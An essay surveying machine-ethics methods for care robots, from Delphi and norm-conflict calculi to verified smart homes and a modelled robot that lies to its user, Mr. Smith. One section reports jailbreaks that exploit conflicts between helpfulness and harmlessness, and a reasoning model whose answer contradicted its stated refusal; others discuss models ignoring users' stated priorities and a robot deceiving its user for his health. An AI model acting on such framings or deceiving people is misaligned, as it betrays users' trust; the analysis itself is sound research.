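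They also found that the decisions of the fictional robots matched human judgment in only 21.2% of cases, and they take the contrast with modern models as evidence against the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. The evidence is weak, because writers have their robots make bad decisions to keep a story interesting, and because a model can recognise a bad answer without having a good goal. If anything, the second test supports Bostrom's claim, since one sentence in the prompt made the same model disagree with people most of the time.

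### Delphi and its version with rules

Delphi learned from examples instead of written principles. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations, mostly made by educated white Americans working online (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a short verdict. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

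Delphi agreed with the human label on 92.8% of judgments held back from training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which had no such training. This measures how well Delphi predicts the judgments of people like those who supplied the labels. It wrongly labels eating with the left hand as normal in India, for example. Jiang and colleagues also combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but about 6% of those concerning people identified by wealth or class, most often the poor and the homeless. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Part of the error may therefore come from Delphi treating the original statements as descriptions of how the world is.

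*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticized the first version of Delphi, arguing that a system that gives a verdict on any situation tells people what is right, whatever its designers intend. It also doubted that judgments from online workers could ever be diverse enough. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts what people think, and they do not endorse its verdicts. That answers the first objection for a research demonstration, but not for a robot that acts on the verdicts, because the robot would be using them as guidance.

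Delphi also makes mistakes that people rarely make, especially about unusual questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. Partly for this reason, Jiang and colleagues built a variant with explicit rules, Delphi-Hybrid. It is hybrid in the sense of joining rules to a learned component, and it works in four steps:

1. It paraphrases the situation and splits it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" gives "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
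2. It collects Delphi's judgment of each version and part, and adds judgments from ten moral principles, such as the one against killing, based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's theory of common morality.
3. It connects these judgments in a graph that records which of them imply or contradict one another.
4. A solver finds the set of judgments that violates the fewest of these connections, and the verdict follows from that set.

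In the bear example, the final verdict is neutral, and the graph shows which judgments supported it and which ones the solver dropped as inconsistent. A principle in Delphi-Hybrid contributes a judgment that the solver weighs against the others, whereas in HERA an action that fails a principle is impermissible under it. This weighing avoids condemning every killing of a bear, but it also means that other judgments can outweigh the rule against killing.

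### Household robots with conflicting values

Delphi and the constitutions both answer questions about text, but a household robot usually has to choose which of several reasonable things to do next. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) gives the example of a robot that finds water spilled in a hallway and a woman crouching there in tears. It could clean the floor before someone slips or try to comfort her, and neither choice is simply correct.

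Their test contains 8,707 such scenes, each with a computer-generated image from the robot's point of view, some background, and several possible actions, for a total of 59,612 actions. Language models invented the scenes, wrote down how each person affected would react to each action, and used those reactions to label the action with the value it serves. Automatic checks and a manual review of the images removed nearly half of the original 16,000 scenes.

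Ten vision-language models used in robotics then chose what to do. Left to themselves, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and they chose actions that protect privacy less often. Han and colleagues next told each model which value to put first:

| | Requested value matches the model's own choice | Requested value conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| The ten models | 65.3% to 79.7% correct | 13.4% to 24.6% correct |
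| Choosing at random | about 35% | about 20% |

When the instruction conflicted with what the model would otherwise have done, six of the ten models did worse than random choice, partly because they could not always tell which action served which value. But even when a model matched the action to its value correctly, it followed the conflicting instruction only 15.9% to 29.3% of the time.

This is a problem for designs like Misselhorn's, in which the robot learns that one user ranks privacy above health. A robot with such a planner could have a perfect record of the user's priorities and still act on its own priorities. Most of the models tested were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow instructions better. Han and colleagues also trained one of the small models on part of the data, which raised its accuracy on conflicting requests from 18.0% to 77.8%. On a different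 test, in which the model had to choose written replies that expressed a given value, its accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 53.5%.

### Norms that settle what a request means

A robot sometimes needs a norm to understand what someone wants. Suppose a person asks for a mug when one is clean and two are dirty. They presumably want the clean one if they are about to serve coffee, and a dirty one if they are washing up. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested whether language models can work out which object is meant in such cases.

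The researchers wrote 120 scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object implied by the norm got the most votes or tied for the most, then generated 9,000 variations by changing details such as the room or the type of object. Seven of the nine groups of scenes each test one norm, such as cooking with clean tools. The other two test conflicts between norms, such as between cleaning up a hazard and cleaning a dirty item.

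Twelve language models, released in 2024 and 2025, then chose an object from a written description of each scene. Adding a precise description in a logical language made little difference on average. Adding a list of the norms made a large one:

| Model | Scene with logical description | The same, with the norms listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 43.4% | 67.7% |
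| Llama-3 3B | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of all twelve | about 44% | about 71% |

Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lack strong knowledge of unspoken norms, although most can follow norms once someone states them. The claim about stated norms is well supported, but the one about unspoken norms is less certain because people did not agree much either. Across the 51 scenes, people chose only the expected object in half of their answers (230 of 460), and chose it along with something else in another 156. Because people could select several objects, these figures are not directly comparable with the models' scores, but a model that gets 60% is not clearly worse than a typical person. In many of these scenes, it would be sensible for a robot to ask which mug the person means, but the test deliberately leaves this out.

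Written norms worked much better here than written values did in the household scenes. One likely reason is that the norms were more specific. "Serve with clean items" almost identifies the mug, whereas "put privacy first" requires the model to work out what privacy involves and then reject the action it would otherwise choose. The science-fiction tests also suggested that specific rules are more robust. A family that wants its robot to respect privacy might therefore get better results from a specific rule, such as knocking before entering the bathroom.

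### Whether language models can weigh norms against each other

Nobody can write a specific rule for every conflict between norms, so a robot also needs to be able to weigh norms in situations its designers did not foresee. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that current language models lack this ability.

Millière's argument starts from the three norms that developers commonly train models to follow, which are to be helpful, honest and harmless. These norms can conflict. For example, a student preparing for a school debate might ask for one-sided arguments in favour of a hateful position. Even if the student is sincere, helping would mean writing something hateful. Developers deal with such cases mainly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. In Millière's view, this only gives the model dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain kinds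 of request. When a new request triggers two conflicting dispositions, the model follows the stronger one, and the wording of the request determines which is stronger. Someone can therefore get a harmful answer by wording the request so that helpfulness seems more important.

People also react automatically, and con artists exploit this. But people can stop and think about how much each norm matters in a particular case. When a supposed colleague urgently asks for a password, an employee can consider what would happen if the colleague were lying, and whether there is another way to help. In the terms of W. D. Ross, whose theory the Andersons also used, the employee moves from two conflicting prima facie duties to a judgment about what to do all things considered.

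Some newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which looks like the kind of deliberation that Millière finds missing. He tested one, DeepSeek R1, and found that requests built around a conflict of norms still worked. He also reports that 28% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1 in a test of the most effective known techniques. Both are first-generation reasoning models, so these results do not establish how well later ones resist such attacks.

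One objection is that people fall for such tricks too, even though they can deliberate. Millière replies that people usually fall for them when they fail to deliberate because they are tired, rushed or upset. This is plausible, but it weakens his inference. If a person can be tricked and still have the ability to deliberate, then tricking a model does not prove that it lacks that ability. It does show that the model is unreliable, which may matter just as much for a robot.

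I think a defender of written principles would reply that the robot does not have to deliberate if people have done so in advance. GPT-4.1 reached 99.6% once it had a list of norms that also stated which norm took priority in the conflicts. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" uses a similar idea in training, by teaching a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. Millière himself calls this promising, and the first results showed fewer harmful answers and fewer refusals of harmless requests.

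The strength of this reply depends on how well such training carries over to conflicts that nobody foresaw. The household tests give Millière some support, because training improved results a lot on scenes of the same type but only a little elsewhere. The other test was very different, however, so a smaller improvement was to be expected. A robot with a few tasks in one home will mostly meet conflicts that its designers can anticipate, but it will also meet people with a reason to mislead it. Mr. Smith, who does not want to exercise, could say that his nurse has excused him for the day, which is much the same trick as claiming that the owner of the red tower has given it away.

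### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful only if it cites what actually produced the decision. A language model can write fluent, convincing reasons for anything it does, including reasons that had little to do with its decision, so a robot that relies on one to explain itself may give unfaithful explanations.

In some of Millière's examples, R1's answer did not match its written reasoning. In several cases, the reasoning included a safety concern, but the model still gave the harmful answer. In another, the reasoning ended with the conclusion that the model must refuse to write a hateful speech. The answer did refuse, but it also contained a second passage of supposed reasoning that set out the speech sentence by sentence. Millière also cites a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, which found that the written reasoning of ordinary language models can be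 unfaithful, especially in large models. His own examples come from attacks on one model, so they do not show how often such mismatches would occur in a home.

In the household tests, a model that had correctly matched an action to the value it served still usually failed to follow an instruction that conflicted with its own preference. A related risk is that such a model could describe its choices in terms of the user's values even when those values did not affect what it chose.

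An engineer can check a stated reason by removing it and seeing whether the decision changes. If the robot says it stopped pressing Mr. Smith because he refused, the engineer can delete the refusal from the scene description and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the robot still stops every time, the refusal was not necessary for the decision. This is the but-for test again, and it fails in the same way if Mr. Smith was also out of breath and either fact alone would have made the robot stop.

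Delphi gives no reasons for its verdicts, but they pass a simple version of this check. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context, and whenever added context changed people's judgment, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction. This shows that the added facts influenced the verdict, which can't be established from a model's own account of its reasoning.

Where the rules are kept also affects how well a robot can explain its decisions. A robot with a constitution in its prompt can accurately quote the rule it claims to have followed, even if that rule made no difference. If a separate logic program computes the verdict, the robot can report the steps that actually produced it. But the program still starts from facts supplied by the language model, which can be wrong. If the model mistook Mr. Smith's joke for a refusal, the robot could truthfully report that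 it stopped because its record showed a refusal.

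## When principles or duties conflict

Suppose Mr. Smith falls in his bathroom, gets up again and asks the robot not to tell his doctor. This can lead to two kinds of conflict. If the robot consults several ethical theories, one may permit telling the doctor while another forbids it. If it follows a single code, that code may contain two duties the robot can't both fulfil, such as protecting Mr. Smith's health and keeping his confidences. Millière cites W. D. Ross's example of conflicting duties, in which someone can't both keep a promise and prevent a serious accident.

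Conflicts between duties in the same code need different treatment from conflicts between ethical theories. A code can include a rule for which duty takes priority, but an ethical theory has no rule for when to follow a rival theory instead.

### Theories that disagree about one act

In a simple HERA model of the fall, a₁ is telling the doctor and a₂ is keeping quiet. Telling him has three consequences: the doctor knows (c₁ := a₁), Mr. Smith's confidence is broken (c₂ := a₁), and he gets treatment (c₃ := c₁). Let a broken confidence be worth −1, treatment +3 and going without treatment −3, with everything else at 0. The robot's intention in telling the doctor is to get him treated. Some of HERA's principles then disagree:

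| Principle | Tell the doctor | Keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permissible (+2) | forbidden (−3) |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden, since it breaks a confidence | permissible |
| Pareto | permissible | permissible |

The principle of double effect permits telling the doctor, because breaking the confidence is not the means of getting Mr. Smith treated. As in the boat case, the verdict depends on the modeller's choices, and it would change if the −1 were assigned to the doctor's knowing instead of to the broken confidence.

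Lindner and colleagues' reasons for using several ethical theories suggest three ways a robot could handle a conflict between its principles. It could act only where the principles agree, follow one theory as its "personality", or signal doubt and ask a person.

**Acting on agreement.** The robot keeps only the actions that all its principles permit. Here no action is left, because telling violates the do-no-harm principle and staying silent violates the utilitarian one. Adding a principle can only remove options, so a robot with more principles will more often have no permitted action. The lie about the junkyard has the same result in HERA's published table, where double effect forbids lying and utilitarianism forbids refraining from it.

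**Following one theory.** The robot applies a single principle, chosen in advance. A utilitarian robot would tell the doctor, and a do-no-harm robot would keep the secret. But some theories only rule actions out, so they can't reach a decision alone. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) built a smart home that could follow Kant's rule against using people merely as means. With that rule alone, the house was as likely to evacuate its occupants on a quiet evening as to turn on the lights. They therefore used the Kantian rule to exclude actions first, then a utilitarian test to choose among the rest.

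When the children in the house were noisy, the robot's utilitarian personality switched on their games console so that a parent could watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian personality did so only for the presents, because the children would benefit from them. For Mr. Smith's fall, the Kantian test would rule out neither option, because the purpose of telling the doctor is to help Mr. Smith. Under the utilitarian test, the robot would then tell the doctor.

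*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) compares agents that may depart from a user's task for moral reasons. Two of the designs combine utilitarian reasoning with duties, but one also preserves its commitment to the assigned task, and the two behave substantially differently.

**Asking a person.** The robot again takes all the verdicts, but when they differ it reports the disagreement and asks what to do. Choosing whom to ask is difficult in this case. Mr. Smith has already given his answer, and asking the doctor would reveal the secret. The robot could ask a nurse about an unnamed patient, but a nurse who visits only one home with this robot would probably guess. The most useful question may be one to Mr. Smith about why he wants secrecy, since he may be afraid of having to move into a care home. (How people react to a robot that admits doubt is an empirical matter.)

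Now suppose that Mr. Smith hit his head and is becoming drowsy, so there is no time to ask anyone:

| Method | What the robot does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on agreement | finds no permitted action and uses its default | with a default of doing nothing, the doctor isn't told |
| Following one theory | applies the theory as usual | depends on the theory |
| Asking a person | waits for an answer | the doctor isn't told until someone answers |

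The smart home does nothing by default whenever its ethical test permits no action. In an emergency, doing nothing has the same effect as deciding to keep the secret, so the default is not neutral. A robot designed to ask therefore also needs a rule for when nobody answers, and choosing that rule means favouring one of the theories.

### Ranking duties by context

The simplest way to resolve conflicts between duties within one code is a fixed ranking, like the priorities Dargasz's bridge robot learned for its default rules. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) uses a table of properties with numerical priorities: protection of life (100), avoiding serious harm (90), autonomy (70), truthfulness (50), privacy (40) and keeping commitments (30). Starting from the highest priority, the program counts how many properties each action violates at each level. It selects the action with fewer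 violations at the first level where they differ, even if that action has more violations at lower levels.

If silence would lead to serious harm, the robot tells the doctor, because a violation ranked at 90 outweighs the violations of autonomy and privacy. Otherwise, silence violates nothing, so the robot does not tell the doctor. The decision therefore depends on a single yes-or-no entry, "causes serious harm", which has to come from outside the ranking.

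Under a fixed ranking, confidentiality can't matter more on some occasions than on others. Juno, the system that Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built around HERA, switches the robot's values according to context. It takes as input a default model, the robot's current beliefs and a set of context specifications. Each specification is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩, where the guard φ is a logical formula that is true in the context and the update f lists what changes there. An update can alter the values of outcomes, who benefits or suffers from them, the system's goals and the background facts, but not the causal equations.

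Juno then repeats the following cycle:

1. It reads its sensors and draws simple inferences.
2. It restores the default model and applies the update of every context whose guard is true.
3. It builds a HERA model and computes which actions are permissible.
4. It selects one of them and carries it out.

In a simple example, darkness in the house has a value of −10 in the evening and 0 at night, while having the lights off always has a value of +1. The house therefore leaves the lights on in the evening and turns them off at night.

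In the example of the fall, suppose that breaking a confidence has a default value of −3 and leaving a fall unexamined has a default value of −1. A utilitarian robot would then keep quiet. A context with the guard "signs of head injury" could change the value of an unexamined fall to −10, and the robot would then tell the doctor.

Two contexts can be true at once, so Juno requires contexts that can overlap to be consistent, meaning that they must not assign different values to the same thing. Consistent contexts can still produce a result together that neither produces alone. Suppose a second context, with the guard "he has asked for secrecy", changes the value of a broken confidence to −20. The two contexts change different values, so they are consistent. But when both are true, telling scores −20 and silence −10, so the robot keeps a head injury secret.

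Formal verification can find such mistakes. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues used a model checker that tries every combination and sequence of contexts. They checked this property:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", B means that the system believes something, and D means that it attempts an action. The formula requires that whenever the house believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate. The checker proved this for both the utilitarian and the Kantian version. The house that failed to evacuate at night, which Dennis and Fisher described later, used double effect. If a property fails, the checker returns a counterexample. For the fall, the property is □(B(head injury) → ◇D(tell doctor)), and the counterexample would be the case where Mr. Smith has asked for secrecy.

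The proof covers only what the system believes, so it doesn't help if the robot misses the head injury. "Eventually" also sets no deadline. The checker can't repair the conflict it finds. The designer could have the head-injury context reset the value of a broken confidence too, but Juno would then reject the pair as inconsistent. The guards would have to exclude each other, for example by limiting the secrecy context to falls without a head injury. With many interacting contexts, the designer would have to write many such exceptions. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues leave conflicting contexts to future work.

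A context is either true or false, but distress and injury come in degrees. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) describes a care robot that must decide whether to open the curtains when doing so may violate the user's privacy. The robot estimates the user's distress using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, and shifts the balance between privacy, health and autonomy accordingly. In the case of the fall, this would avoid a sudden change of behaviour at one threshold, though somebody would still have to define "highly distressed".

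### Norms that change as people talk

Juno's contexts have to be written in advance, but people state and revise their wishes as they go along. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) infer what a person currently permits from everything that person has said. They use a defeasible calculus, a set of inference rules whose conclusions hold only until something overrides them.

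The program takes a series of time-stamped statements and translates each into a context, a type of behaviour and a verdict (obligatory, optional or impermissible). It also needs a default for matters nobody has mentioned. By default, sharing sensitive information is forbidden and harmless acts such as walking are allowed.

When sharing is forbidden by default, the robot may share something only if the person has stated a permission that covers it and no prohibition defeats that permission. A prohibition that applies to the same case defeats the permission in two situations:

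- The prohibition came later and is at least as broad as the permission.
- The permission covers some behaviour that the prohibition does not, whichever came first.

The output is whether a given act is permissible. For Mr. Smith's fall, it depends on what he has said and sometimes on the order:

| He says first | He says later | May the robot tell the doctor? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't share my medical information. | You may tell my doctor about falls. | Yes. The permission makes an exception. |
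| You may tell my doctor about falls. | Don't share my medical information. | No. The prohibition cancels the permission. |
| You may tell my doctor about my health. | Don't tell my doctor about this fall. | No, and the order makes no difference. |
| You may tell my doctor about my health. | Don't discuss what happens in my bathroom. | No, and the order makes no difference. |

Olson and colleagues prove a theorem for each of these patterns. A robot that follows the rules can never conclude that the same act is both permitted and forbidden. Their 2024 calculus had similar rules but used a less expressive logic and made no default assumption.

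The rules can still give an answer the speaker would not want. Suppose Mr. Smith says "Don't tell my doctor about falls" and a month later adds "In an emergency, you may tell my doctor anything about my health." The prohibition defeats the later permission under the second condition, because the permission is broader and covers more than falls. The robot therefore doesn't tell the doctor about a fall, even in an emergency. The rules take into account how broad the behaviours are, but not how specific the contexts are. To allow the robot to report a fall in an emergency, Mr. Smith would have to say "In an emergency, you may tell my doctor about falls."

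Olson and colleagues tested the calculus in SocialBot, a program that learns people's preferences about food, drink and academic subjects and answers questions about them. It replied correctly in all 1,536 synthetic dialogues, which covered the possible combinations of conflict for this one task. The researchers labelled the correct replies themselves. The result is good evidence that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules match what people mean.

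SocialBot's replies can also reveal private information, which would matter to Mr. Smith. It replies that it doesn't know when it has no information, and that it can't say when it has information it may not share. A doctor who asked about falls and heard "I can't say" could work out that there had been one. Using the same reply in both cases would prevent this.

The calculus can't weigh Mr. Smith's wishes against anyone else's, because it handles only one person's norms at a time. It also treats obligations as permissions. An instruction such as "You must tell my doctor if I fall" would allow the robot to tell the doctor but wouldn't require it to. The method therefore settles conflicts among Mr. Smith's own instructions, but not the conflict between his privacy and his health.

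### Colouring a graph of norms

*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020), a master's dissertation, presents a method that takes norms from several people. It draws on argumentation theory, the study of which sets of arguments a reasoner can accept when some attack others. Joyce treats each norm as an argument and each conflict as a mutual attack.

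The input is a list of norms, the pairs that conflict, and a policy for comparing them. For the fall, the norms could be:

1. Keep this fall secret (from Mr. Smith, today).
2. Report every fall to the doctor (from the doctor, last year).
3. Answer the doctor's questions about falls (from the doctor, last year).
4. Remind Mr. Smith to take his tablets (from the nurse, last year).

Norm 1 conflicts with norms 2 and 3, and norm 4 conflicts with nothing. The program draws a graph with a point for each norm and a line for each conflict, then colours the points so that conflicting norms always have different colours. It scores each colour by the policy, for example by counting how often its norms are more recent than the ones they conflict with, and outputs the norms of the best-scoring colour.

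Here two colours are enough, with norms 1 and 4 in one and norms 2 and 3 in the other. The policy decides which wins:

| Policy | Winning norms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the newer norm | 1 and 4 | keeps the secret |
| Prefer the more specific norm | 1 and 4 | keeps the secret |
| Prefer the higher authority, with the doctor above the patient | 2 and 3 | reports the fall |

(These results follow the policies as Joyce describes them in words. The printed formula for recency rewards the older norm, and the one for specificity, read literally, rewards the more general norm.)

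If the doctor's norms win, the robot also stops reminding Mr. Smith about his tablets, only because norm 4 had the other colour. Joyce's second algorithm corrects this by adding every norm that doesn't conflict with the winners. A further version keeps the losing norms but applies them only where no winning norm applies. If secrecy wins, norm 2 becomes "report every fall except this one", which is a sensible compromise. If reporting wins, norm 1 has no cases left to cover.

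Joyce proves that the first algorithm always produces an "admissible" set of arguments, meaning one that has no internal conflicts and attacks every argument that attacks it. But when all attacks are mutual, any set without internal conflicts is admissible, so "keep the secret" and "report the fall" are each admissible on their own. The proof ensures that the robot's norms are coherent but does not determine which of them it should follow.

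In tests with 16 norms and randomly placed conflicts, the first algorithm kept more norms than dropping conflicting norms at random, but fewer than an existing method that looks for the largest admissible set. Joyce did not test the versions with curtailment. The number of norms kept is a poor measure for a care robot, since one norm about a head injury may matter more than ten about tidying.

### Winfield's robot at the edge of a hole

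*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an instructive experiment on conflicting duties that used small wheeled robots. One robot, A, which Winfield later called an "ethical zombie", had a simulator that the researchers call a "consequence engine". A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H could avoid obstacles but could not detect a virtual hole 60 centimetres wide in the floor, and it headed straight for the hole.

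Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions for 10 seconds ahead and estimated the danger to each robot. On the scale in their example, 0 is safe, 4 a slow collision and 10 a fall into the hole:

| Action of A | Danger to A | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If all of A's actions are equally safe for the human, A chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the human, in this case "ahead right", which puts A in the human's path. Winfield (2025) explains that the 4 really stands for obstacle avoidance, so the robots do not touch. H swerves to avoid A and misses the hole. The real robots used a weighted score instead of this simple rule, and A rescued H in every run.

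The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, so that both approached the hole at about the same time. The results of 33 runs were:

| Robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

A therefore saved nobody in 42% of the runs, although Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that there was clearly time to save one. Videos showed A starting towards one robot, detecting the other, changing course and arriving too late for either. The engine started afresh every half second and kept no record of which rescue was under way. A succeeded when small differences in timing or position happened to favour one robot.

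The robot's conflict arose within a single ethical theory, which gave it two equally strong reasons to act. Robohub's later article on the same robot quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who classes its ethics as consequentialist. In Mr. Smith's home, the same engine would compare the danger to him with and without a call to the doctor, but it would give his wish for secrecy no score. If the designer added a score for that wish and the scores were close, the robot might start the call, detect his distress, hang up, detect his pain and start calling again.

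Winfield and colleagues deliberately did not program a rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. A rule would have required almost no extra computation, since A would only have had to store its first target and keep to it until that robot was safe. This would probably have saved at least one robot in most of the 14 failed runs, and A could still have gone back for the second when there was time.

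Each rule for choosing whom to save has a different moral drawback. Helping whoever the robot notices first favours people its sensors detect easily, perhaps those who are nearer or wearing brighter clothes. Tossing a coin gives both people the same chance, but ignores differences that might matter, such as how likely each rescue is to succeed. A ranking by age or health would use such differences, but its designer would have to defend it to the family of the person left behind. Following any of these rules would still have been better for H and H2 than saving neither.

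### Whether an explicit ranking hides a moral choice

Critics can object that every method here contains a contestable moral choice that looks technical. In Juno, the choice is how large to make the values. In the calculus, it is which default to use and how to treat broad permissions, and in the coloured graph, it is the policy. A line of code could give Mr. Smith's doctor authority over him, even though he never agreed to it.

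Defenders reply that people can at least inspect an explicit ranking, and a later version of the hole experiment supports them. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the experiment on a grid of 25 squares. Their engine ranks types of actor, such as humans and robots, in an explicit order of precedence. It keeps the actions least harmful to the first type, then narrows those to the ones least harmful to the next. The robot chooses the remaining move that brings it closest to its goal.

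A model checker proved that a human never fell if the robot believed this human was in danger and it had a safe path to them. It could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. Further analysis showed that human 1 never fell, while human 2 sometimes did. The order of precedence treated both humans alike, but the robot always moved first to the corner nearest its goal, which left the hole between it and human 2. An ordinary navigation rule therefore determined who would be safe, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose. The researchers discovered this because the program was explicit enough to check.

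The consequences of a ranking can be hard to see from the ranking alone. In Drechsler and Plump's table, non-discrimination is a "hard" rule, so the program rejects any action that violates it if another action doesn't. In their example, the rule sensibly stops a robot from discriminating to avoid a minor inconvenience. But the same rule makes the program choose an action that endangers someone's life over a discriminatory action that would save it. Some people would accept this and others would find it appalling, but few would notice it from the word "hard" in a table. Drechsler and Plump call their ordering illustrative and don't claim it is universally right.

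Inspection also shows only the ranking, not whether the program's inputs are right or whether a planner will follow the ranking. The models that Han and colleagues tested often failed to follow it.

The reply therefore answers the charge that a ranking hides the choice, if someone also tests the ranking's consequences. The choice remains just as open to dispute, and the reply helps only people who can object. Juno's developers ask in their ethics statement whose values such a system captures and whom its designers don't consult. A fair procedure for Mr. Smith would be to show him, before any fall, what the robot will report and in which circumstances, and let him dispute it then.

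Leaving out the ranking would not avoid the problem. Drechsler and Plump's program reports when two actions violate the same properties, because an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of ethical certainty. Reporting the tie is a good approach when a person can take over, but nobody could at the edge of the hole, and the robot without a tie-breaking rule saved neither in 14 runs. A robot in that position could choose at random and say afterwards that it had done so.

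## Whether a robot may lie

Mr. Smith's robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it can't get him to exercise. The good result depends on the harm, because Mr. Smith exercises only as long as he believes the lie. This differs from the trolley and boat cases, where the harm does nothing to bring about the good result.

In the model by Lindner and colleagues, the robot can lie (a₁) or refrain (a₂). A chain of equations connects the lie to his health:

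- c₁ := a₁ (Mr. Smith has a false belief)
- c₂ := c₁ (he is motivated)
- c₃ := c₂ (he exercises)
- c₄ := c₃ (he is healthy)

The false belief is worth −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. The robot intends the lie itself and Mr. Smith's health.

The utilitarian principle permits the lie, which totals −1 + 5 = +4, and forbids refraining, which totals −5. The Pareto principle permits both because neither option dominates the other. Lying adds a false belief, while refraining loses the good health that lying achieves.

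The principle of double effect forbids the lie because it uses a bad means to a good end. The lie meets the other four conditions, since the act is neutral, the robot intends something good and nothing bad, and the total is positive. Suppose the program sets c₁ to false but leaves a₁ true, so that the robot lies but Mr. Smith doesn't believe it. He then stays unmotivated and unhealthy. His false belief, which is bad, is therefore a but-for cause of his health and so a means to it.

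### A bad act or a bad effect

Lindner and colleagues also describe a second way to model what is wrong with lying. A consequentialist would give the −1 to the false belief, as above, while a deontologist would give it to the act of lying. Double effect forbids the lie either way, but other verdicts change:

| Principle | −1 for the false belief | −1 for the act of lying |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | must lie (+4 against −5) | must lie (+5 against −5) |
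| Pareto | may lie or refrain | must lie |
| Double effect | may not lie: bad means | may not lie: bad act |
| Deontological | may lie or refrain | may not lie |
| Do-no-harm | may not lie | may lie or refrain |

(The published results cover the first three principles and give a single Pareto verdict, which fits the model with the bad belief. The other entries follow from the formulas.)

The deontological principle evaluates only the act and the do-no-harm principle only its consequences, so their verdicts swap when the −1 moves from the belief the lie causes to the lie itself. The Pareto principle also ignores the value of the act, so after this change the lie has no bad consequences in the model and dominates refraining. A modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself, and so assigns −1 only to the act, gets a robot whose Pareto principle requires it to lie. Assigning −1 to both the act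 and the belief avoids this.

### Changing the numbers and the options

Let the false belief cost k instead of 1. The lie then totals 5 − k, and the utilitarian principle permits it as long as

5 − k ≥ −5, that is, k ≤ 10.

At exactly 10, the options tie and the robot may choose either. The limit is this high partly because the model counts Mr. Smith's good health as a gain and his poor health as a loss. If poor health had the value 0, the limit would be 5.

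Double effect has no such limit, because its condition on means depends only on whether the false belief is bad and the health is good. Raising the value of health from 5 to 1,000 therefore changes nothing. A robot following double effect would refuse to tell a trivial lie that would save Mr. Smith's life, whereas a utilitarian robot would deceive him about almost anything if the benefit to his health were large enough.

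Both verdicts assume that the robot must either lie or do nothing. Suppose it could also appeal to him honestly, for example by explaining that exercise would help him keep climbing his own stairs. If this always worked, the honest appeal would total +5 and the utilitarian principle would forbid the lie. The Pareto principle would also forbid it, because the honest appeal would achieve the same health benefit without giving him a false belief.

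An honest appeal may well fail. HERA's models don't include probabilities of success, but these are easy to add. If the lie works with probability p and the appeal with probability q, the expected totals are 10p − 5 − k and 10q − 5. The utilitarian robot may lie only if p − q ≥ k/10. With k = 1, the lie has to be at least ten percentage points more likely to work than the appeal, and a robot that has never tried an honest appeal can't know whether it is.

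### Using Mr. Smith as a means

Lying to someone for his own good is a natural test for Kant's rule against using people merely as means. Lindner and Bentzen's *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, which adds people to HERA's models, also lists the goals of each action. The definitions are:

- An action treats a person *as an end* if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none of its goals harms them.
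- An action treats a person *as a means* (reading 1) if something it brings about affects that person and also causes one of its goals.
- An action treats a person *as a means* (reading 2) if anything it directly brings about affects that person.
- An action is permissible if it treats as an end everyone whom it treats as a means.

Lindner and Bentzen let the modeller choose between the readings. They don't work through Mr. Smith's case, but the lie is permissible under the definitions. The false belief affects him and causes the robot's goal, so the robot uses him as a means on both readings. But the goal is his own health, so the robot also treats him as an end.

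This is surprising, since Kant condemned lying even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Under the formula, the lie is like one of the paper's examples, in which Bob has his leg amputated to survive. The amputation harms him but serves a goal that benefits him. The formula does forbid Kant's example of a false promise, in which Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends never to repay her, because Bob's goal harms Alice and does nothing for her. The formula's result depends on who benefits, not on whether the person agreed or would have agreed. Mr. Smith might well object that the robot bypassed his judgment, even if he is glad to be healthier.

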